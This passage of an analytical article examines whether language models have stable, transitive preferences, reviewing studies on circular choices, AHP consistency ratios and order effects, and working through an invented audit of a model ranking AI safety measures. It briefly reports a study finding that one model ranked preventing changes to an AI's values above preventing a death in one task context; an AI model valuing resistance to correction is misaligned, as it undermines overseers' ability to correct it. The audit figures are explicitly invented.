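- The weak utility model requires a single order such that, in every pair, the judge picks the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 0.5. This is weak stochastic transitivity.
- The high certainty model requires the same thing with a probability of at least 0.9.
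- The general random utility model allows the judge to hold several orders and draw one at random for each answer. A set fits if some mixture of the 5,040 possible orders reproduces all 21 probabilities.

A judge's choices can fit either the weak model or the mixture model without fitting the other. Suppose a judge always picks A over B and B over C. Every order in the mixture must then put A above C, so the mixture model requires the judge to always pick A over C too. If it does so only half the time, its choices fit a single order, as the weak model requires, but they don't fit any mixture. If a judge instead picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6, its choices fit a mixture but not the weak model, because its majority choices are circular.

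| Sets that fit, out of 12 | Single order, at least 0.5 | Single order, at least 0.9 | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **All five, out of 60** | **36** | **8** | **13** |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices had only partial and unstable structure. Within a single set of seven options, though, the choices look more consistent. The models put the options in a perfectly consistent order in 36 of 60 sets. A judge choosing at random has a 0.24% chance of doing so in any one set, and would probably not do so in any of the 60.

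Most of the 24 failures were also narrow. A set fails if even one of its 35 trios forms a circle, and 15 of the failed sets had exactly one, which gives a coefficient of consistency (ζ) of 0.93. The worst set, from Llama 4, had five circles and a ζ of 0.64. The circles that the researchers list add up to 39 in 2,100 trios, or 1.9%. That is slightly below the 2% to 5% that Pokharel and colleagues found when smaller models compared homeless households and emergency patients.

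The other two tests are very demanding. To pass at 0.9, a model has to be nearly certain about all 21 pairs, so a sensible judge that rated two of the violations about equally bad would fail. A model can fail the mixture test because of small differences between probabilities that are all close to 1. If a judge picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, it must pick A over C at least 98% of the time, so 95% would be a failure. The one Llama 4 set that passed at 0.9 failed the mixture test. The figure of 13 out of 60 is therefore weak evidence that the models' choices were disorderly.

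One contradiction does look persistent. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each made circular choices among three violations in the second block, in both presentation orders. The violations were a staff member talking over a mayor's speech (authority), a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog (emotional care), and a retired general vowing never to buy American products (loyalty). First-token probabilities involve no sampling, so chance can't explain this, and a simple preference for one position is an unlikely cause. The preferences may still have been slight, so a small change of wording could remove the circularity.

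### Swapping the two situations

Presentation order had a more worrying effect. Swapping the two situations changed either the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. Two of the four unchanged combinations produced the circle just described. Only the other two, both from GPT-5.2, produced the same complete ranking both times.

Some models' rankings changed much more than others' between the two orders. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced a ranking in both orders in nine cases, and the two rankings were always similar, with a Kendall's τ between 0.71 and 1 (calculated from the published rankings). The other three models produced a ranking in both orders in five cases, and their second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first, with a τ between −0.62 and −0.90.

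In the most severe block, with the situations in one order, Grok ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst offender and the joking ambassador as the least bad. Swapping the situations reversed those two positions, though Grok was at least 90% certain on every pair.

Position bias doesn't easily explain these reversals. A model that always favoured the first situation would rank the principles in the order the researchers listed them, then in reverse order after the swap. But these models' rankings before the swap look like moral judgements. Gemini's ranking in the fifth block, for example, was identical to GPT-5.2's.

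Another possibility is a mistake in recording which label stood for which situation in the swapped prompts, since that would also reverse a ranking. Nothing in the paper indicates this, and Wasson and colleagues treat the reversals as real order effects. They have published the probabilities, so someone could check, and it would be worth doing so before relying heavily on the figure of 26 out of 30. The number of sets that fit each model of choice would be the same either way, because reversing a ranking still leaves the situations in a ranked order.

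### What averaging did

Studies of models' moral views often average the answers to many questions. To test the effect of averaging, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and ran the same tests on the averages. After averaging, four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture, though none was decisive enough to pass at 0.9. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Someone who saw only these averages would think that the four models shared a stable and rather human set of moral priorities.

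For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. According to the paper's text, the same is true of GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears twice in the detailed results, once for each order of the fourth block. On the mixture test, the contrast between the average and the individual sets was starkest for Gemini, whose average passed although none of its 12 sets did.

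Averaging can only help on that test, because if every set fits some mixture of rankings, the average fits a mixture of those mixtures. When the choices must fit a single ranking, averaging can help or hurt, and it hurt Llama 4 badly. None of Llama 4's individual sets had more than five circles, but its averaged choices had at least 11, more than the 8.75 that random choices would average. Where a model gives nearly opposite rankings in the two orders, the averages are close to one half, and small remaining differences decide which option wins.

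Wasson and colleagues call the tidy averaged rankings an aggregation artefact. That seems right if the aim is to predict what a model will choose in a particular case. It seems a little harsh if the aim is to learn how bad the model considers disloyalty in general, because averaging over six different examples of disloyalty is a reasonable way to find out. Requiring an exact match is also strict. DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ from one of their individual rankings only by a swap of two adjacent items.

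Disagreement between the sets is harder to justify for safety measures, because different wordings of one question about incident reporting describe the same measure, whereas the six blocks describe different acts.

The averaged ranking is limited evidence of how models rank principles, because the scenarios also differed in severity. People had rated the physical-care violation as more wrong than the loyalty violation in every block, so a model that responded only to severity would also rank physical care above loyalty.

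### Whether reasoning would help

Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models because they couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Reasoning before answering might make a model's rankings of the same violations either more or less consistent. The team also left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't report probabilities, and they used only one wording of the question.

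Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes language models' choices more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. One set of three options was telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that causes a death. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. But in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, judges told to reason step by step showed less position bias and more circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

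The two results may not conflict. The older judges were ordinary chat models told to explain themselves, while Tak and colleagues used models with a built-in reasoning mode. Some of their questions also had an obvious best answer, such as the larger sum of money, and reasoning should help more with those than with a close call between two safety measures. The models Tak and colleagues describe in most detail are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. None of these studies of answers, values or rational choice tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the published rates of circularity may be too high for those models, but it would be unwise to assume this without testing them.

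### Circles among Schwartz's values

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, looked for circular rankings much less directly. They had nine models choose between two actions at each step of 3,302 dilemmas, which GPT-4o had written with five steps of rising difficulty. Language models also labelled each action with the value behind it, using lists that included the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. The researchers then calculated how often the models chose each value over each of the others.

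Three models produced a clear circle between self-direction (independent thought and action), conformity (not breaking social norms) and stimulation (excitement and novelty):

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GLM-4-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction beats conformity | 61% | 63% | 65% |
| Conformity beats stimulation | 83% | 79% | 77% |
| Stimulation beats self-direction | 60% | 60% | 80% |

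Claude's choices also formed a circle of tradition over conformity, conformity over stimulation, and stimulation over tradition.

Most of the study's other examples are not cycles. In its main one, DeepSeek-V3 preferred care to sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity to fairness 57% of the time, and care to fairness 52% of the time. These preferences rank care first, sanctity second, and fairness third, though the paper treats the 52% as a tie and calls the pattern a cycle. They satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not strong stochastic transitivity, which would require care to beat fairness at least 59% of the time.

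Even the clear circles may depend on very few choices. The listed figures for stimulation against self-direction are all multiples of 20%, and those for tradition against stimulation are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that only a few dilemmas compared each pair. If five dilemmas compared stimulation with self-direction, one different choice by each model would have removed the circle for Claude and Gemini.

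The comparisons also come from different stories. A model might choose conformity over stimulation when the exciting option is dangerous, stimulation over self-direction when the exciting option is harmless, and self-direction over conformity in a third story. Each choice can be sensible even though the labels form a cycle. The labels are also debatable, since human checkers accepted about 84% of those for Schwartz's values. Cycles among the labels therefore can't establish Wu, Sheng and colleagues' conclusion that models imitate patterns in their data and have no stable principles.

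### Safety against other values

In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked models to resolve conflicts between values that matter in building AI systems for medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. Their main results cover the eight models whose answers varied least in an initial trial, including o1-preview, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked each question 50 times and stated each conflict in both directions. The models consistently favoured safety over both human autonomy and transparency.

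These results can't reveal a circular ranking involving safety. The models never had to choose between autonomy and transparency, and because they preferred safety to both, either choice would have been transitive. The study did compare all three pairs among privacy, fairness and performance, but the models generally ranked performance below the other two, which also rules out a circular ranking in the overall pattern.

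The models' ratings did, however, conflict with their choices in direct comparisons. When Yamani and colleagues asked the models to rate seven values one at a time, safety came second from last, ahead of only autonomy. Transparency was rated higher, but the models chose safety over it when the two were compared directly. The type of application can't fully explain this, because both tasks covered the same four uses. The models may rate safety low for an application such as music streaming unless a question mentions reducing it. A tester who used only ratings would have placed safety near the bottom, while one who used only pairs would have placed it above transparency, and neither would have found a circle in the answers.

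Safety in this study is also a product quality, weighed against others. A model that ranks safety first could still rank evaluations, security and incident reporting inconsistently by how much they would help achieve it.

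## Whether a language model has stable weights to measure

Yamani and colleagues' study found that a model's ratings can conflict with its choices. Either answer can misstate the model's priorities only if the model has priorities that stay the same when the question changes. AHP assumes such stable priorities, and the usual interpretation of the consistency ratio depends on that assumption.

### What AHP assumes

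AHP models each judgement as a_ij = (w_i/w_j) × ε_ij, where w_i and w_j are weights and ε_ij is the error. In *Decision-Making with the AHP*, Saaty (2001) requires every ε_ij to be close to 1. Saaty later described the weights as priorities that "underlie" the judgements.

The equation holds for any matrix and any set of weights, because ε can be defined as the judge's ratio divided by the ratio of the weights. It becomes a substantive claim about the judge only if we also require every ε to be close to 1 and the same weights to be behind every answer. The consistency ratio tests whether one set of weights fits one set of answers, but not whether the same weights would fit the next set.

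Some statisticians treat each comparison as a noisy measurement of a hidden true ratio. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) traces this approach to Genest and Rivest, among others. On this view, averaging more answers brings the tester closer to the true ratios, but only if those ratios don't change.

Saaty called weights "meaningless" if they come from strongly inconsistent judgements, because their ratios would not be close to the answers. He was less strict about how long the weights had to last, and conceded in 2013 that the influences AHP measures can be "passing and very transient". That causes little trouble when a person fills in a whole sheet in ten minutes, because the weights only have to last that long. But if a language model gets each pair in a separate prompt, its weights would have to be the same in every prompt.

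The assumption can fail in three ways, and each leaves different traces:

| What produces the answers | Ratio for one set of answers | What happens on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, with small errors | Low | The same weights return |
| No weights at all | Usually high | The same contradictions may return |
| Weights that depend on wording or context | Low | Each context gives different weights |
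| Several sets of weights, sampled at random | Varies from run to run | Runs disagree, but their average may look consistent |

A judge with no weights might compare each pair on whatever stands out in that pair. It could compare evaluations with security by how soon each would help, and security with incident reporting by how much each would cost, without giving security a value of its own.

### How coherent rankings make a circle

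A judge that samples from several rankings can produce a circle even though each ranking is coherent. Suppose it uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Evaluations | Security | Interpretability |
| **2** | Security | Interpretability | Evaluations |
| **3** | Interpretability | Evaluations | Security |

Evaluations beat security in two of the three rankings, security beats interpretability in two, and interpretability beats evaluations in two, so with enough samples the judge's majority choices form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with rankings in place of voters. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Ramon Llull noticed the problem in church elections in the thirteenth century, about 500 years before Condorcet.

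Two rankings cannot produce a circle of preferences if the judge applies them without error, because the majority choices follow the more common ranking. They can produce one if some preferences are weaker than others, as in Wasson and colleagues' example, where averaging two presentation orders creates a circle.

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in such a circle, so in any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. The example reaches this limit, with probabilities of 2/3 each. If a judge instead made each choice in the circle 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. A tester can therefore rule out a mixture of rankings for some circles, provided the answers are sampled at an ordinary temperature. At temperature 0, a slight majority becomes a certainty, so every circle appears to exceed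 the limit.

A judge that switches between sets of weights can get very different consistency ratios from one test to the next. Suppose a judge gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to evaluations, security and interpretability half the time, and weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 the other half. If the tester asks about each pair once, in separate prompts, each answer may come from either set. The ratio will be 0 a quarter of the time, 0.32 half the time and 1.38 a quarter of the time.

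If the tester collects many answers for each pair and takes their geometric mean, the ratio falls to 0, because the geometric mean of consistent matrices is also consistent. The averaged weights are about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, which puts security first. A tester who saw only the averaged matrix would report perfect consistency and a top priority that neither set of weights ranked first. This is another reason to calculate a separate ratio for each run.

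### The case for stable weights

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

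They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x,y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the model is behaving as though it had a single scale of value.

The fit improved as models became larger, and for the largest, the probability that preferences among a random trio of options formed a circle fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions,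 added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs.

This is good evidence against the idea that models have no preferences and invent each answer separately. It is weaker evidence about how they rank safety measures, because the outcomes included an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of ten dollars, which a judge can rank without finely tuned priorities. A list of roughly equal measures has far more pairs that are close in importance.

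The utilities also aren't AHP weights, because their ratios have no meaning. Adding 5 to every utility changes the ratios but none of the predicted choices. Mazeika and colleagues get exchange rates by varying quantities, for instance to find how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. A tester who wanted ratios from choices alone could similarly vary the funding for each measure.

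In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they seemed to value in return for good essays, translations and other writing. They concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences act as incentives or affect behaviour in other contexts.

### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, giving seven versions from worst to best. Then they compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

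For each comparison, the test was whether the model chose the outcome at least as often at each step up as at the step before. The table shows how many of the seven-step sequences passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models. The largest did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit the idea that coherence grows with scale, but three models from one family are too few to settle that question.

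The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. One small dip among seven steps counts as a failure, so a judge with sensible preferences and a little noise could fail often. A judge that always picked the first option would produce a 50% win rate at every step and always pass. Ajayi and colleagues add other measures of the trend for reasons like these.

The idea would apply easily to safety measures. If faster reports are better, a judge that prefers security to incident reporting when companies must report within a week should not prefer security more strongly when they must report within a day.

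### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested robustness by changing things that shouldn't matter, while Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task. They asked five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Each model compared every pair from a set of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context.

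The order of the outcomes was broadly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 means the same order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. The changes were larger among human lives, animals and the model's own survival than among world events, where nuclear war stayed at one end of the list. With Claude, preventing changes to an AI's values outranked preventing a single death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but for none when there was no task.

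The exchange rates changed more than the order did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This probably overstates the instability, because it compares the extremes of five estimates, each with some sampling error. Between two contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of 1.55, which would still matter to someone using AHP weights to divide a budget.

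In a separate experiment, in which models compared countries, ordinary rewording mattered less than a change of task. For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrases produced significant changes in 10% of tests, and changes of task did so in 37%. Huang and Diggans similarly found that wording had little effect on consumer preferences. Weights that are stable across five paraphrases of one question may still change if the model is drafting a law or a press release.

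These shifts may occur because the model's values change or because it is predicting what a Reddit post would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. The distinction doesn't matter for AHP, because the weights behind the answers change either way. Asking without a task doesn't avoid the problem, since some of the more unusual rankings came from that context. The safest choice is to ask within the task the ranking is for.

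### Several orderings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young directly tested for several sets of weights. They had seven open models compare jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment.

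The researchers first tested whether a single ordering plus noise could explain the choices. They ranked the items by average win rate and measured how far each trio fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Then they simulated judges with a single ordering, whose chance of choosing an item depended only on the gap between the two items' win rates. The real models' shortfalls were larger than the simulated judges' in nearly every case, and they remained significant when the researchers looked at one prompt and one presentation order at a time.

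Within a single prompt and order, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by as little as 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) and as much as 0.09 (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). Both differences were statistically significant, but only the second would worry many people.

The test also assumes that every item is equally noisy. Suppose a judge's utility for A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while its utilities for B and C stay very close to 1 and 0. It will nearly always choose B over C, but choose A over C only about 75% of the time. That breaks strong stochastic transitivity, even though the judge has one ordering throughout. Mazeika and colleagues' model allows unequal noise, so the test doesn't rule it out. Some of the contradictions are harder to explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before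 an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

To look for separate orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model that allows a judge up to five. In the model, the judge draws one ordering at random for each choice, then either applies the Bradley–Terry rule to it or, some of the time, flips a coin. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is close to 1 if one ordering has nearly all the weight.

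| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | Populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 |

In most cases, predictions for held-out pairs were as good or better when the method allowed several orderings, so the extra orderings aren't just overfitting. The highest counts of orderings are less trustworthy, because the method became less reliable in simulations with five orderings.

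The number of orderings also depends on the task. Gemma 4 needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes. A tester therefore can't use results from other tasks to decide whether a model has stable weights for safety measures.

A model's extra orderings can come from factual errors rather than different moral outlooks. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, so this disagreement comes from confusion about a fact. If a model sometimes ranks incident reporting first and sometimes last, the cause may be two defensible views or an error about what incident reporting involves.

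A mixture also can't explain all the contradictions. Gemma 4's answers to the car dilemmas failed the test for a single noisy ordering, but the mixture model found no second ordering in them. The same happened with three models on half-lives. Unequal noise may have caused these contradictions, or the models' comparisons may not depend on fixed weights.

### Putting a price on the options

The models in that study were fairly small. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They described a customer to each model and asked for the most, in dollars, that the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also described two offers and asked by how many dollars the price of the second would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

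If one set of dollar values lies behind the answers, several ways of comparing the options should give the same number. Suppose the model's estimates of what the customer would pay are $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and both have the same price. A direct comparison should show that the first is worth $60 more. Comparing each with a third flight and adding up the differences should also give $60. This last check is the dollar version of a_ij × a_jk = a_ik.

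Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. The table shows how often the direct comparison differed significantly from the indirect estimates, and how often direct comparisons and separate valuations clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Differed from a chain of comparisons | Differed from separate valuations | Valuations reversed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
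| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

No model gave answers that all fit a single set of values. Every model's pairwise answers agreed with one another more often than with its separate valuations. The consistency ratio is calculated only from pairwise answers, so it would not detect the larger inconsistency between those answers and the valuations.

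For flights and hotels, Qwen's answers were further from the best-fitting values than any other model's, so its low figures don't make it the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied so much that 15 repetitions could not establish many of the differences.

The disagreements were also modest for flights and apartments, where the typical misfit was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price, but they were larger for hotels, at 18.9% to 44.9%. The preferences seldom reversed, so the order of the options seems much more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. The models were also estimating what a described customer would pay, which is a different task from stating their own priorities.

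### Whether people are any different

One could reply that people don't have fixed weights either. They often work out what they prefer when someone asks, and the form of the question affects the answer. Ford and colleagues accept this and say the useful comparison is with human inconsistency on the same questions, which they did not measure.

One survey gives a rough idea of how stable people's priorities are. Sato and Tan, in *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons*, had 370 Japanese students judge four political issues, once by ranking them and once by AHP. For 250 students (67.6%), the two rankings were identical or differed only by one swap of adjacent issues. Unrelated rankings would be that close about 17% of the time, so the students' answers clearly reflected real preferences. But for nearly a third of the students, the two methods gave noticeably different priorities.

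Research on whether people's choices are transitive is fairly reassuring. According to Ford and colleagues, Tversky showed in 1969 that people can make intransitive choices, but later work found that violations occur mostly among options of nearly equal value. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that serious violations are rare once the analysis allows for noise.

That defence of human transitivity lets a person's ranking change from one occasion to the next, like that of the academic who always met her student near that day's classroom. A person may therefore be transitive on every occasion and still lack the one lasting set of weights that AHP assumes, so the comparison with people does more to weaken AHP's assumption for humans than to support it for models.

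People have an advantage when they notice a contradiction, because they can decide what to think and stick to it. A model can revise its answers within a conversation, but the revision won't carry over to a new prompt unless someone includes it.

Carpitella, Kratochvíl and Pištěk (2024), in *Multi-criteria decision making beyond consistency*, make a different argument: intransitive preferences can be valid. Their example is a fund manager who chooses between three assets and prefers whichever is more likely to give the higher return:

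- D returns 9% with probability 1/3, and otherwise nothing.
- E loses 1% with probability 1/3, and otherwise returns 5%.
- F always returns 3%.

D beats E with probability 5/9, E beats F with probability 2/3, and F beats D with probability 2/3. The manager's preferences form a circle, although she has made no mistake and would give the same answers every time. If she entered the odds as her ratings (1.25, 2 and 2), her consistency ratio would be 0.25. It would be wrong to treat this inconsistency as error, because she has no underlying weights that her answers could misreport.

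The example shows that a clear rule can produce a circle, but the rule isn't a very good one. It doesn't account for how much better one return is than another, and all three assets have the same expected return of 3%. Someone choosing safety measures usually cares how many deaths each would prevent, as well as which is more likely to prevent more. Asking how many deaths each measure is expected to prevent would avoid this kind of circle. But if a tester asks which measure is more likely to do better, a circular answer may be correct.

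### What the ratio means without stable weights

Suppose a judge compares seven safety measures and gets a consistency ratio of 0.05. The consistency index is then 0.066. The variance of small errors is about twice the index, so a typical answer is off by about 36%. If AHP's assumption holds, this is an estimate of how much the judge's answers differ from its real priorities.

Without the assumption that the judge has one stable set of weights, the calculation is the same, but the 36% is only the typical distance between the judge's answers and the ratios of the weights calculated from them. It describes how well seven weights summarise 21 answers. It can't be treated as the error in estimating a hidden set of weights, because there may be no such set or several.

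That description is still useful because a low ratio means someone can replace the 21 answers with seven weights and lose little information. If the ratio is high, the weights summarize the answers poorly, whether the cause is noise, a mixture of rankings or a rule like the fund manager's. The ratio describes one set of answers, not the model, so each new context or run needs its own ratio.

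## Reaching and reporting a verdict

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a tester has to run all of them and decide what the combined results mean for the ranking.

### An invented audit

Suppose a tester asks a model to compare the five safety measures in pairs by how much each would reduce the risk of mass deaths over the next two years. The tester takes ten samples in each presentation order, at temperature 1. Each reply names a winner and gives a number from 1 to 9. All the figures in this audit are invented.

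| Comparison | Wins when listed first | Wins when listed second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations over security | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 17 of 20 |
| Security over interpretability | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 17 of 20 |
| Interpretability over evaluations | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| These three over the other two (six pairs) | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 119 of 120 |
| Incident reporting over transparency reports | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

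The tester starts with the reversal rate. The majority choice was the same in both orders on nine of the ten pairs. On the other pair, the model chose whichever measure came first every time, so the reversal rate is 10%. More samples of the same two prompts wouldn't settle that pair, because the model's answer depends entirely on the order.

Averaging over all 200 answers would have hidden this. The judge chose the first option in 112 of them, a position bias of 0.06. Norman and colleagues advise testers to check that a highly repeatable judge has a bias below 0.10 before calling it reliable, and this judge would pass.

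The tester next counts the circular triads. Evaluations, security and interpretability each win three comparisons. However the tester settles the undecided pair, one of the other two measures wins once and the other never wins. The number of circular triads is therefore T = 10 − 9 = 1, and the coefficient of consistency is ζ = 0.8.

To compute the consistency ratio, the tester builds a matrix from the judge's most common rating on each pair. The judge rates each measure in the circle 2 against the next, and rates all three 4 against both incident reporting and transparency reports. The undecided pair gets a 1, the value that *Not All Criteria Matter* uses when the two orders disagree. The largest eigenvalue is 5.312, and the ratio is 0.07, which passes. Entering a 2 for the undecided pair, in either direction, would raise the ratio only to 0.08.

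Saaty's published random index still applies to a matrix built from the most common rating for each pair, because a judge that answers at random is equally likely to give any of the 17 values on the scale most often. Averaging the 20 answers for each pair would lower the ratio even for a judge that answers at random.

### Confirming the circle

The circle has a majority on every link in both orders, so pooling the orders did not create it. But on its weakest link, interpretability beat evaluations in only 15 of 20 comparisons. A judge with no preference would produce at least that many wins about 2% of the time.

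That would be significant if the tester had suspected this circle in advance, but the tester noticed it only after looking at the answers, and five options allow 20 such circles. Dividing the 5% level by 20 gives 0.25%, which requires at least 17 wins on each link. Only two of the three links reach 17, so the circle isn't yet established.

The tester therefore collects 100 new answers for each link, half in each order. Evaluations beat security 83 times, security beats interpretability 81 times, and interpretability beats evaluations 74 times. If the judge had no real preference, the chance of 74 or more wins would be less than one in a million. The new answers confirm the circle, and the result needs no correction because the tester chose this circle before collecting them.

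The three win rates in the new answers add up to 2.38. If the judge were switching at random between coherent rankings, they could add up to at most 2, and the difference is too large to be sampling error. The inconsistency may instead arise because the judge compares different pairs on different grounds, or counts how many considerations favour each measure.

The verdict should include the size of the preference as well as its statistical significance, because with enough samples even a trivial preference becomes significant. For this reason, Ford and colleagues reported their models' inconsistencies in dollars and as a share of the price. Even with a clear 74% preference, the judge still chose the other option about a quarter of the time.

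### The verdict

The consistency ratio passes, the ranking of the top three fails, and the last pair is undecided. In a report, this might read:

> The model ranks evaluations, security and interpretability above incident reporting and transparency reports. It has no consistent order among the first three. Its choice between the last two depends on which comes first in the prompt.

Whether the failure matters depends on how many measures there is money for. If there is money for exactly three, it doesn't matter, because the model clearly separates the top three from the rest. If there is money for one, two or four, the model's answers can't settle which to fund.

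For other judges, the ratio and the circles combine like this:

| | No circles | Circles present |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratio of 0.10 or less** | The order and the weights both summarise the answers well. | The options in a circle have no order. The weights may still do for dividing a budget. |
| **Ratio above 0.10** | The order is usable, but the sizes of the weights are not. | The weights are unusable, and only the order outside the circles stands. |

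A high ratio without circles often has a harmless cause, such as a scale that stops at 9 or a program that enters the same number for every win. If there are also circles, the tester should first check whether the program recorded any answers backwards.

The tester has to check the reversal rate before using this table, because a judge that always picks the first option would fall in the top left cell. The tester should also repeat the whole test, since a ranking without cycles may still change from run to run.

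### Reporting tiers

The simplest response to a confirmed circle is to report tiers instead of a full ranking. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) puts two options in the same tier if a chain of wins leads from each to the other. As long as every pair has a winner, each option in a higher tier has beaten every option in a lower one, so the tiers have a clear order.

In the invented audit, evaluations, security and interpretability form the top tier. Incident reporting and transparency reports can share the lower tier, with a note that they share it because the judge's choice between them depended on the order in which they were presented, not because its preferences were circular.

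Some evidence suggests that options in a circle are alike. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank documents for 43 search queries. Keyword-matching scores varied about 40% less among documents in the same tier than among neighbouring documents that weren't tied. This evidence is fairly indirect, since two documents can share keywords without being equally useful. When two safety measures share a tier, it means only that the judge's answers don't establish which is more important, not that they are equally important.

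Tiers can also hide too much of a judge's ranking. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a single wrong answer can merge a long chain of options. If a judge ranks seven measures in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all seven end up in one tier and the report omits their order. A tester should confirm such an answer with new samples before merging the options.

If the budget runs out partway through a tier, the tester needs a tie-break to choose among the measures in it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a secondary signal, which for search results could be the original search score. For safety measures it could be cost, but the tester should choose the tie-break before seeing which measure it would select.

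### Splitting the criterion

Tiers make sense when the options are too close to tell apart. *ELSPR* describes a second source of circles, in which each option is best on a different criterion. In that case, it may be better to split the question by criterion and ask again. The judge would compare the measures on how many deaths each could prevent, then on how soon each would work, with a new matrix for each criterion.

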